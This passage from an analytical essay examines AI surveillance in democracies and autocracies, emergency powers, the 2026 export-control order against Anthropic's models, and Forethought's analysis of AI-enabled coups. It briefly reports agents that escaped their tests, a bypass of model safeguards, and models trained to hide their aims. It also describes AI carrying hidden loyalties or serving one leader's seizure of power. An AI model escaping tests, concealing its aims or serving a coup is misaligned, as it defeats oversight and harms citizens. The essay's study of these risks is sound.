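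Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

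Both decisions concern how the department treated a supplier. Neither settles whether it may use AI to analyse Americans' purchased data.

### Would the public have found out anyway?

Defenders of democracy can reply that people know about these abuses because democracies exposed them. Newspapers printed the stolen FBI files over the attorney general's objections. Senators questioned CIA officials in public, and judges ruled against the NSA. East Germans couldn't read the files the secret police kept on them until their dictatorship fell.

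The reply is much stronger for what happened after exposure than for exposure itself. Only the FBI searches came to light mainly through official oversight. COINTELPRO was exposed by a burglary and the NSA's collection of phone records by a leak. Britain admitted its programme only after other leaks and a lawsuit, and the Manhattan Project stayed secret until the government chose to announce it. The burglars risked prison and kept their identities secret for decades. The United States charged Snowden with espionage, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. In these cases, a democracy's advantage was that others could safely publish, investigate and vote after someone had broken the law to inform the public.

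The reply also has a statistical weakness, because the table omits programmes that haven't been exposed. The typical delay before exposure is therefore probably longer than 13 years, but nobody can say by how much, or how many programmes are still secret.

Some of what democracies have done in secret may never become known, because officials can destroy the evidence or avoid creating it. In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered staff to destroy the MKUltra files. Much of what historians know about the program comes from boxes of financial records that survived because they were in the wrong archive. Nobody counted the searches that agents made with the FBI's filtering tool in 2024, so the Brennan Center thinks the true number for that year is probably unknowable.

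## Does AI surveillance differ between democracies and autocracies today?

Secret American and British programmes show that democracies spy on their own people, but they don't show whether democracies do it differently from autocracies. Both kinds of government now use AI to recognise faces, track cars and choose whom to investigate, and enough is public about some of these systems to compare them.

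### Six systems in six countries

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied one AI system from each of six countries. They followed each through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. They were looking for features that contribute to six characteristics of authoritarianism:

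- **Coercive capacity:** the executive's power to use or threaten force.
- **Accountability erosion:** the removal or weakening of oversight.
- **Symbolic safeguards:** protections that exist on paper but that nobody enforces.
- **Information control:** monopolising or manipulating information, including through invasive monitoring.
- **Anticipatory repression:** coercing or intimidating people before they have done anything.
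- **Boundary control:** shutting particular groups, especially minorities, out of rights or political life.

They expected the features to differ greatly between regimes, but found some in every country.

| System | Government | Purpose | Characteristics it contributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Recording number plates to trace cars | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards |
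| Live facial recognition vans | Britain | Finding suspects among passers-by | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands (Amsterdam) | Detecting welfare fraud | Boundary control |
| Lavender | Israel (used in Gaza) | Identifying suspected militants as targets | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | China (Xinjiang) | Identifying supposed security threats | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control |
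| Sfera | Russia (Moscow) | Taking metro fares by facial recognition | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression |

Sania and colleagues conclude that regime type alone does not explain the risk. Yet of the systems they studied, only the Chinese and Russian ones contributed to information control or anticipatory repression. Moscow's authorities introduced Sfera as a modern payment method, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested past protesters ahead of major holidays, before any new protest had begun. Symbolic safeguards, which exist formally but are ignored in practice, appeared only in the American and Israeli systems, perhaps because autocracies have fewer safeguards in the first place.

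With six cases, patterns like these could be due to chance. The researchers also chose systems that had enough public documentation in English and already counted as surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so it is not very surprising that each had some authoritarian features. They consulted most of their sources in July and August 2025 and found little about how several of the systems worked or had been tested.

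The study's most important limitation is that it covered only features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them to later research. A court's power to shut a system down, for example, would not have counted in that system's favour. The study is therefore good evidence that democracies use AI in ways that can support repression, but weak evidence that they do so as much as autocracies.

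### Xinjiang's police platform and America's cameras

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, use a system called IJOP to combine data from many sources and flag people for investigation. The region is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Flock Safety, a private American company, makes cameras that read number plates.

| | IJOP | Flock Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it? | Regional police and officials | Police, businesses, homeowners' associations and residents |
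| What data does it draw on? | Biometric and medical records, utility use, locations, digital communications and second-hand car records | Plates seen by cameras in more than 6,000 cities, along with state and national police databases |
| Whom does it single out? | Uyghurs, including people who donate to mosques or preach without permission | Drivers whose plates match a police database or a user's search |
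| What limits its use? | Little public information about any safeguards | Police must record a reason for each search, but the reasons are often vague |
| What can happen to someone it flags? | Detention or a re-education camp | Police harassment, sometimes because of outdated records |

IJOP is centralised, so whoever commands the police controls it. Flock's network is fragmented, and it is often unclear who is responsible for a particular search. Flock also cannot detect abuse by its users. Private customers own the data from their cameras and can share it informally with the police, but they receive no legal or ethical training. Federal agencies can use this sharing to get around state laws on licence-plate data, much as they use data brokers to avoid needing warrants.

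The most repressive part of IJOP, selecting people for detention, may also be the least advanced. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes Xinjiang's system as using AI-driven risk scoring. But according to Sania and colleagues, IJOP uses advanced computer vision to collect data and only simple rules to determine whom to detain. If so, mass detention required a government willing to lock people up for ordinary religious behaviour and enough officers to do it, but not accurate predictions.

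### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched roughly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

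Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. An estimate based only on variation in unrest due to the weather was nearly twice as large, which makes it more likely that the unrest caused the purchases.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. The researchers again used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which police cannot choose. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that favours protest should have less effect where police already own more of it. In simplified form, their model is:

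unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI) + prefecture and quarter effects

The weather score measures how much unrest the weather would predict, and the AI stock is what police had bought by the previous quarter. In the baseline estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in the weather score raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average AI stock. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same increase in the score raised unrest by only about 0.69 standard deviations, a reduction of about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the weather's effect by more than half, though cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

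AI bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. But the baseline margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues also caution that they do not claim China's stability rests mainly on AI. Because they studied only China, their results cannot show whether the same technology would suppress protest in a democracy.

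Their data on police staff help test the argument that AI could free autocrats from their dependence on enforcers. Police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. AI seems to have replaced some patrol officers, but the police still needed people to interpret its output and act on it.

The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of winning their first police contract after local unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including software for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

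### Who buys surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, compiled 1,636 announced trade deals in such technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies (those with a Polity score of at least 7) averaged 18 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies.

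However, mature democracies are richer and buy more of most kinds of advanced technology. After adjusting for this, the study found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI, relative to other advanced technology, than mature democracies did. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to them than to mature democracies, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such bias.

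Autocracies and weak democracies were also seven to ten percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. No such pattern appeared for mature democracies, or for purchases from the United States. Imports were not already rising before the unrest, which supports the view that unrest led governments to buy.

The study's most striking result concerns what happened to elections. In 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. The 45 mature democracies showed no consistent decline. It would be easy to conclude that Chinese AI undermines weak democracies, but the evidence does not go that far:

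- The result combines weak democracies with autocracies, so it does not show what happened in weak democracies alone.
- The main comparison covers the whole period from 2005–2007 to 2018–2020, so some of the decline may have come before the imports. A further test did find a decline in the two years after imports.
- Imports from the United States during unrest went with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain.

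Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. Arms imports from China followed a similar pattern during unrest, which fits this explanation. The study therefore supports the claim that governments under pressure seek out surveillance AI, but not that the technology made their elections worse.

AI surveillance may still make repression easier for governments that lack China's resources. China built its digital surveillance on top of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations that already watched people closely. Carrozza and colleagues argue that a government without such local monitoring can now buy important parts of the system ready-made, and they think the danger is greatest in countries that are already becoming more autocratic. A facial recognition network may also be hard for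 a later government to remove once it is connected to a national identity database.

### Why AI has not given autocrats complete control

A government that uses AI surveillance has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the system flags them. A lower threshold means the police punish more innocent people, who may then turn against the government, but a higher one means they miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

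The problem is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose police scan a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

Better AI probably cannot remove this trade-off, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say, but it could make the trade-off much smaller. If the system were right 99.99% of the time, it would flag only about 100 innocent people, few enough for the police to investigate individually. The trade-off restrains only rulers who object to punishing innocent people or fear the reaction. In Xinjiang, the authorities accepted very many false alarms. A government that already knows whom it wants, as Moscow's police did with past protesters, needs AI only to recognise those people's faces.

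People also hide what they think, which is a more lasting obstacle to accurate prediction. Frightened citizens pretend to be loyal, use coded language or leave their phones at home, so the data make a government look more popular than it is. Protesters against China's Covid controls in 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, so censors had no forbidden words to find. Officials also distort the data, as they have with harvest and growth figures. In Henan province that year, officials reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

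The China Dissent Monitor, which Carrozza and colleagues cite, shows that recorded dissent in China has continued to rise despite heavy surveillance. This is compatible with the finding that facial recognition suppresses some unrest. Unpaid wages and land seizures can lead more people to protest even if AI deters others, and nobody can observe how many would have protested without AI surveillance.

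Surveillance also does not disperse a crowd. Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many women continued to defy it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests across the country. The government survived by using live ammunition, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Lian points out that autocrats still rely on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. Amodei expects AI to remove this dependence. It has not yet done so, though armed drones could reduce the dependence in ways that cameras cannot.

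More autonomous AI might itself be disloyal. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that states may become unable to hold to account the systems they are building into their basic functions, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies. This is an argument from legal theory rather than evidence about a particular regime. Unlike a facial recognition program, an AI agent with access to police databases might pursue aims its operators did not intend. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 make this worry more plausible, though they were not being used for state surveillance.

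### When the system is wrong

AI surveillance tools do not differ much between democracies and autocracies. Both buy facial recognition, some of it from the same Chinese companies. Legal limits differ somewhat more. Britain has no dedicated law on police use of facial recognition, only a patchwork of recommendations, and the officers who operate the camera vans have wide discretion. Russia has a law on biometric data, but it exempts the police and intelligence services.

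Democracies and autocracies differ most clearly in what happens to people whom a system wrongly targets. In Amsterdam, tests showed that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag welfare applications from people who were not Dutch or had a non-Western nationality. It also performed worse than the city's existing method. Outside evaluators had access to the system, the city disclosed its pilot results, and officials shut the system down.

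In Moscow, police used the metro's cameras to identify Nikolay Glukhin after he held a one-man protest in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that using facial recognition in this way, without strict safeguards, had violated his right to privacy. But Russia had withdrawn from the court's authority the year before, so the ruling could help people in other countries more than it could help him. A Uyghur wrongly flagged by IJOP, the police data system in Xinjiang, has even less chance of a remedy, because China's courts answer to the same party as the police.

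Amsterdam is a favourable example, however. Britain's vans and Flock's cameras are still spreading, and an American driver may never learn that someone searched for their car. Foreigners are also less protected, as Lavender's use in Gaza illustrates. The system reportedly had an error rate of 10%, and someone killed because of an error could not appeal. The Israeli military says analysts check that each target is lawful under international law, but reporters found that they spent only about 20 seconds on each one, checking that the target was male.

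## What happens to a democracy's limits in an emergency?

Most democracies have rules that let the government set aside some of its own limits in a crisis. About nine in ten national constitutions contain such rules, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016. A government that holds frontier AI could use emergency powers to take control of a laboratory or to use its models against the population. The argument for democracies holding frontier AI therefore depends partly on which checks still work during a state of emergency.

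### How a state of emergency works

Typically, the president or cabinet declares that the country faces a war, revolt, disaster or epidemic. Power then moves from the legislature and the courts to the executive, which may rule by decree, ban gatherings or detain people without trial. Many constitutions require the legislature to approve the declaration soon afterwards and to vote again on any extension.

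Countries differ a great deal in how much emergency power their constitutions grant. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) compared 351 constitutions and built an index of emergency powers that reflects factors such as who may declare an emergency and what the executive may then do.

The US Constitution has no general emergency clause, though it allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during rebellion or invasion. Instead, Congress has passed laws granting more than 100 powers that a president can use by declaring a national emergency under a 1976 law, which requires nobody else's approval. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and he can renew it as often as he likes. Congress can vote to end it, but he can veto the measure, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both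 chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the measure, and the House failed to override him.

### Who should decide?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is "he who decides on the exception". He thought that no law can list every danger in advance, so someone must decide when the normal rules stop, and that person stands above the rules. For example, after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, Germany's president signed a decree suspending civil liberties at the request of Hitler's cabinet. The decree stayed in force until the regime fell.

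South Korea is a counterexample. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament. But 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted unanimously to lift it, and Yoon did so about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. A constitution can therefore divide decisions about an emergency among several bodies. Schmitt's followers would be partly right to reply that the vote counted only because the soldiers did not stop it by force, and that no constitution can guarantee such restraint.

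The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency. They say the executive has the secret information and can act quickly, and that judges who second-guess it will often be wrong. They also doubt that emergency powers usually outlive the emergency.

Evidence from disasters gives little support to the idea that executives handle emergencies better with fewer limits. In another study, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. They suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. However, floods involve few secrets, so this is a weak test of whether to defer to the executive on terrorism or espionage.

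Bruce Ackerman, also a law professor, proposed in 2004 that the executive should be able to act alone for only a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. Another two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. A minority could therefore soon end an emergency that only the governing party wanted by voting against an extension.

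The votes on the USA Patriot Act, the main American surveillance law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, give a rough idea of what Ackerman's plan would do. The House passed the Act in October 2001 by 357 to 66, or 84%, enough to clear even the plan's highest threshold. In December 2005 it voted to make most of the Act's temporary powers permanent by 251 to 174, or 59%, just short of the lowest threshold. The plan would therefore have made no difference in the weeks after the attacks but might have four years later. It also has a gap, because a legislature can write emergency powers into ordinary law by a simple majority. France did this in 2017, when it ended a two-year state of emergency.

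### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the estimate to 75%. The estimate evidently depends on how they model the effect, though it is large either way. Both figures are relative, so if a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 3.5%.

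*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency* (Good Authority, 2019) draws on a study of 54 cases in which V-Dem's experts saw democracy erode substantially or break down. It reports that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in democratic collapse. Its main example is Turkey, where President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government then jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

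Turkey also illustrates the main problem with the evidence, which is that emergency declarations and democratic decline could go together even if declarations did no harm. Turkey's democracy had been declining for several years before the coup attempt, and an attempted coup can damage a democracy with or without a declared emergency. Crises may therefore cause both the declarations and the declines. A leader who already intends to dismantle checks may also declare an emergency to make that easier. Lührmann and Rooney adjust for factors such as economic development and inequality, but nobody can adjust for a leader's intentions. They compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy as well as something that makes it sicker.

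One study suggests that politics, as well as danger, affects whether governments declare emergencies lawfully. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful. Unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions. Formal limits therefore seem to restrain democratic governments more than autocratic ones. But more permissive rules did not lead to greater compliance, since unlawful emergencies were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one.

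Covid-19 was close to a common shock, since almost every government faced the same virus within a few months. Ninety-nine governments declared emergencies in spring 2020 alone. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline. One was Hungary, whose parliament passed a law letting Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. The law lasted less than three months, but the government declared further emergencies, and in 2022 it changed the justification from the pandemic to the war in Ukraine.

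V-Dem researchers tracked 144 countries during the Covid pandemic and found no relationship between violations of democratic standards and reported deaths. There is no sign that breaking democratic rules saved lives in that emergency. Reported deaths make secretive governments look better than they were, so the true comparison could be worse for them.

### The internment of Japanese Americans

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed an order letting military commanders exclude anyone from areas they chose. The order did not mention Japanese Americans. A month later, Congress made it a crime to disobey military orders in those areas. The army then removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, and held them in camps. In Hawaii, where the attack had taken place, the authorities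 interned fewer than 2,000 of about 158,000 residents of Japanese descent, though everyone there lived under martial law.

Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, refused to leave his home and was convicted. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three, accepting the army's judgement that exclusion was necessary. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any future official who could claim an urgent need. The same day, the Court ruled in another case that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it conceded was loyal. The army had announced the end of mass exclusion the day before. The last camp closed in 1946.

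Undoing the legal basis took much longer. President Ford formally ended Roosevelt's order in 1976, and Congress repealed the criminal penalty that year. In the early 1980s, researchers found that government lawyers had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court, including FBI and communications regulator findings that contradicted the army's claims that Japanese Americans were signalling to enemy ships. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983. In 1988 Congress apologised and gave each survivor $20,000. The Supreme Court repudiated its ruling only in 2018, calling it "gravely wrong the day it was decided". It did so in a decision that again deferred to the president on national security, upholding Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

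Posner and Vermeule's argument relies on the executive having better information, but here the executive withheld information that undermined its case. They can still point out that the exclusion ended before the war did. The judges' deference harmed a small minority, and most of the immigrants in that minority could not vote because the law barred them from citizenship.

### What remained after 11 September

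Congress authorised military force a week after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks. Sixteen of the Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005.

| Power | Start | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency over the attacks | September 2001 | Presidents renewed it every year for more than two decades |
| Military force against those responsible and their allies | September 2001 | No end date; presidents used it in many countries |
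| Searches that agents disclose to the target only later | October 2001 | Permanent from the start |
| Wider sharing of wiretap information with intelligence agencies | October 2001 | Temporary at first; permanent from 2006 |
| Wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones, and broad orders for business records | October 2001 | Congress renewed them several times, then let them lapse in March 2020 |
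| Detention at Guantánamo Bay | January 2002 | The Supreme Court let detainees challenge it in 2008; 15 remained in January 2025 |
| Harsh CIA interrogation | 2002 | President Obama banned it in 2009, and Congress restricted it by law in 2015 |

Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 temporary provisions permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed after more than 18 years, and only after the exposure of the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made one of them controversial. An expiry date did not guarantee that Congress would seriously reconsider a power, but it meant that the power could lapse if Congress disagreed about renewing it, whereas a power without a date stayed in force if Congress disagreed about repealing it.

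Courts did limit detention, but slowly. Some men had been held at Guantánamo for six years when the Supreme Court ruled that they could challenge their imprisonment in federal court. If the government misused an AI system that improves every few months and courts took as long to respond, several new generations of models would be developed before a remedy came.

### Powers that could reach an AI company

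American officials have several ways to compel an AI company, and most do not need a declared emergency.

| Power | What it could do to an AI company | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Make it accept government contracts and fulfil them first | The president considers this necessary for national defence | Runs until 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it |
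| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners receive its technology | The Commerce Department finds a national-security risk | An order can last until the department withdraws it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | One year, renewable without limit |
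| Communications Act, section 706 | Close or take over communications facilities, perhaps including a data centre's connections | The president proclaims a state or threat of war | Six months after the war or threat ends |
| Supply chain laws | Keep it out of government contracts | Officials find that it poses a security risk | No automatic end |

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for turning the law into a general-purpose economic tool. Recent uses include vaccines, clean energy and natural gas. President Biden also used it in a 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

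In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic during their contract dispute. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the legality would depend on what the government demanded. An order to supply the government with the existing model ahead of other customers would resemble past uses of the Act, but an order to retrain the model without its restrictions would be new. Trump has since said that the Act and other existing laws are enough to control AI threats. Experts warn that these laws are untested on frontier models, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026).

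Congress used a stopgap funding law to extend the Defense Production Act, which was due to expire in September (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). A longer renewal has support from both parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill, which a House committee approved 41–0, would let presidents use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Because a president can declare a national emergency alone, this apparently tighter limit might mainly produce more declarations.

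### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before it gave any foreigner access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

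The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. It cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

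The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although the user never receives the weights. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software was not an export, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's reading a considerable stretch. The department's best argument is probably that distillation needs only a model's answers, not its weights, but the order covered far more people than those likely to attempt distillation.

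Both sides agreed that researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how serious it was. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method revealed only some software flaws that weaker models could also find, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic has the most to gain from this account, but anyone with access to those other models could check the claim.

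On 26 June the department exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's own staff from the order on Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for testing.

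No president had declared an emergency. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other departments and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Although the order had ended, he still used it as a threat, adding that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that this amounts to the compulsory approval of new models that Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed.

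Some checks worked. Anthropic announced the order the same day, Bloomberg published the secret letter four days later, and a customer sued on 23 June. But negotiations with the executive ended the controls before any court ruled on whether they were lawful.

### When the race itself is the emergency

Emergency powers exist to deal with threats to a country's survival. The argument that democracies must lead in AI or face domination by an autocracy describes such a threat. Officials who believe it have a reason to classify research, commandeer computing power or override a company's objections, and to explain themselves to Congress later. The people most convinced that democracies must lead may therefore be the most willing to suspend the checks that made a democracy preferable.

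This can happen without a declared emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute studied five stable democracies that later declined, and found that leaders used formal emergency powers, extraordinary powers that worked the same way without the legal label, and rhetoric that presented their measures as urgent. The June order rested on export-control law, so it needed no declaration. Talk of an AI race makes such measures seem urgent indefinitely because, unlike a flood, the threat of a rival catching up never passes. Gordon M. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks a global pause is out of reach without Beijing's cooperation, which he considers unlikely. If he is right, the emergency would have no foreseeable end.

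This does not make the argument for democratic holders self-defeating, because a democracy can face a real threat with most of its checks in place. In May 1940, with German armies advancing, the House of Commons debated the conduct of the war so fiercely that the prime minister resigned. The United States held a presidential election in 1944, during the same war. Amodei wants any government power to block dangerous models to come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

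Such protection would have to apply when officials are most certain they cannot wait. Under Ackerman's schedule, Congress would have had to vote on the June order within two weeks or let it lapse. Instead, members of the House questioned Kessler about it in July, after the department had withdrawn the order.

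## Could AI remove the checks that make a democracy safer?

The South Korean legislators who voted down martial law in 2024 depended on soldiers and officials to respect the vote. Courts also depend on other people to obey their rulings, including rulings against a president. If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, a democracy could keep its constitution and elections but lose the people who make its checks effective.

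### Why rulers need other people

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through the East German city of Leipzig against the communist government. Armed police and soldiers stood ready but did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that security forces restrain a government in two ways. Their members can refuse orders, and if the government badly mistreats the population they come from, they may overthrow it or let others do so. Armed drones that followed every order would remove both restraints.

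East Germany also needed many people to watch everyone else. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants (Page, 2026, *AI and democracy*). With AI, a government could instead assign a software agent to each citizen. Democracies rely on officials too, including civil servants who decide how a law applies to a particular person and who can delay an order they think illegal, resign over it or tell a journalist.

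Rulers also need money. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for 11 years, but he recalled it in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. A government that could fund itself with taxes from a few AI companies would have less reason to bargain with millions of workers.

Experts can reveal what they know as well as withhold their skills. Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's collection of phone records, had worked for the agency as a system administrator. Two months after his leak, the NSA's director said the agency would cut about 90% of its system administrators by automating their work. The agency had an obvious security reason, but the cut would also leave fewer people able to expose the next unlawful programme.

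A democracy might automate these jobs even if it doesn't want to escape its checks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in an arms race, commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and cheaper, and that refusing to adopt it may look irresponsible. The race to keep AI from authoritarian governments could therefore lead democracies to give up a safeguard that distinguishes them from autocracies.

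### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experienced even an attempt. Soldiers there tend to stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. The paper describes three ways advanced AI could make that loyalty matter less.

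AI could remove these checks by openly obeying one leader. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to insist that military AI follow his orders. Its developers might train it to obey both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority if they conflict, and the military might rush it into service during a war before anyone decides. A leader would not have to automate the whole army to seize power, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other units did not intervene.

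A leader could do something similar in civilian offices by replacing officials with AI systems that put his directives first. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Governments also have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could enforce neglected tax or licensing rules against all his opponents and leave his supporters alone. Each case might be lawful on its own, which would make the pattern hard to challenge in court.

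AI could also have a hidden loyalty. Forethought thinks senior executives of AI companies are the most likely source, because they have great power over how their companies build models. Once AI does most of the development work, few employees may be able to notice tampering, and one compromised model could pass its loyalty to the models it helps to build. An army that tested only the finished product might miss the loyalty. Researchers have already trained experimental models to conceal their aims, but in 2025 doing this to a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult.

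The remaining route is exclusive access to powerful AI, which is possible even if the state has automated nothing. A few executives or officials might have sole use of a system far better than anyone else's at political strategy, persuasion or hacking. Restrictions meant to keep dangerous abilities from criminals can create this situation. The limits on access to Mythos Preview and to the 2026 findings about encryption were reasonable, but they left small groups with abilities that others lacked. Forethought recommends sharing such abilities with several independent groups, including auditors and legislators from more than one party.

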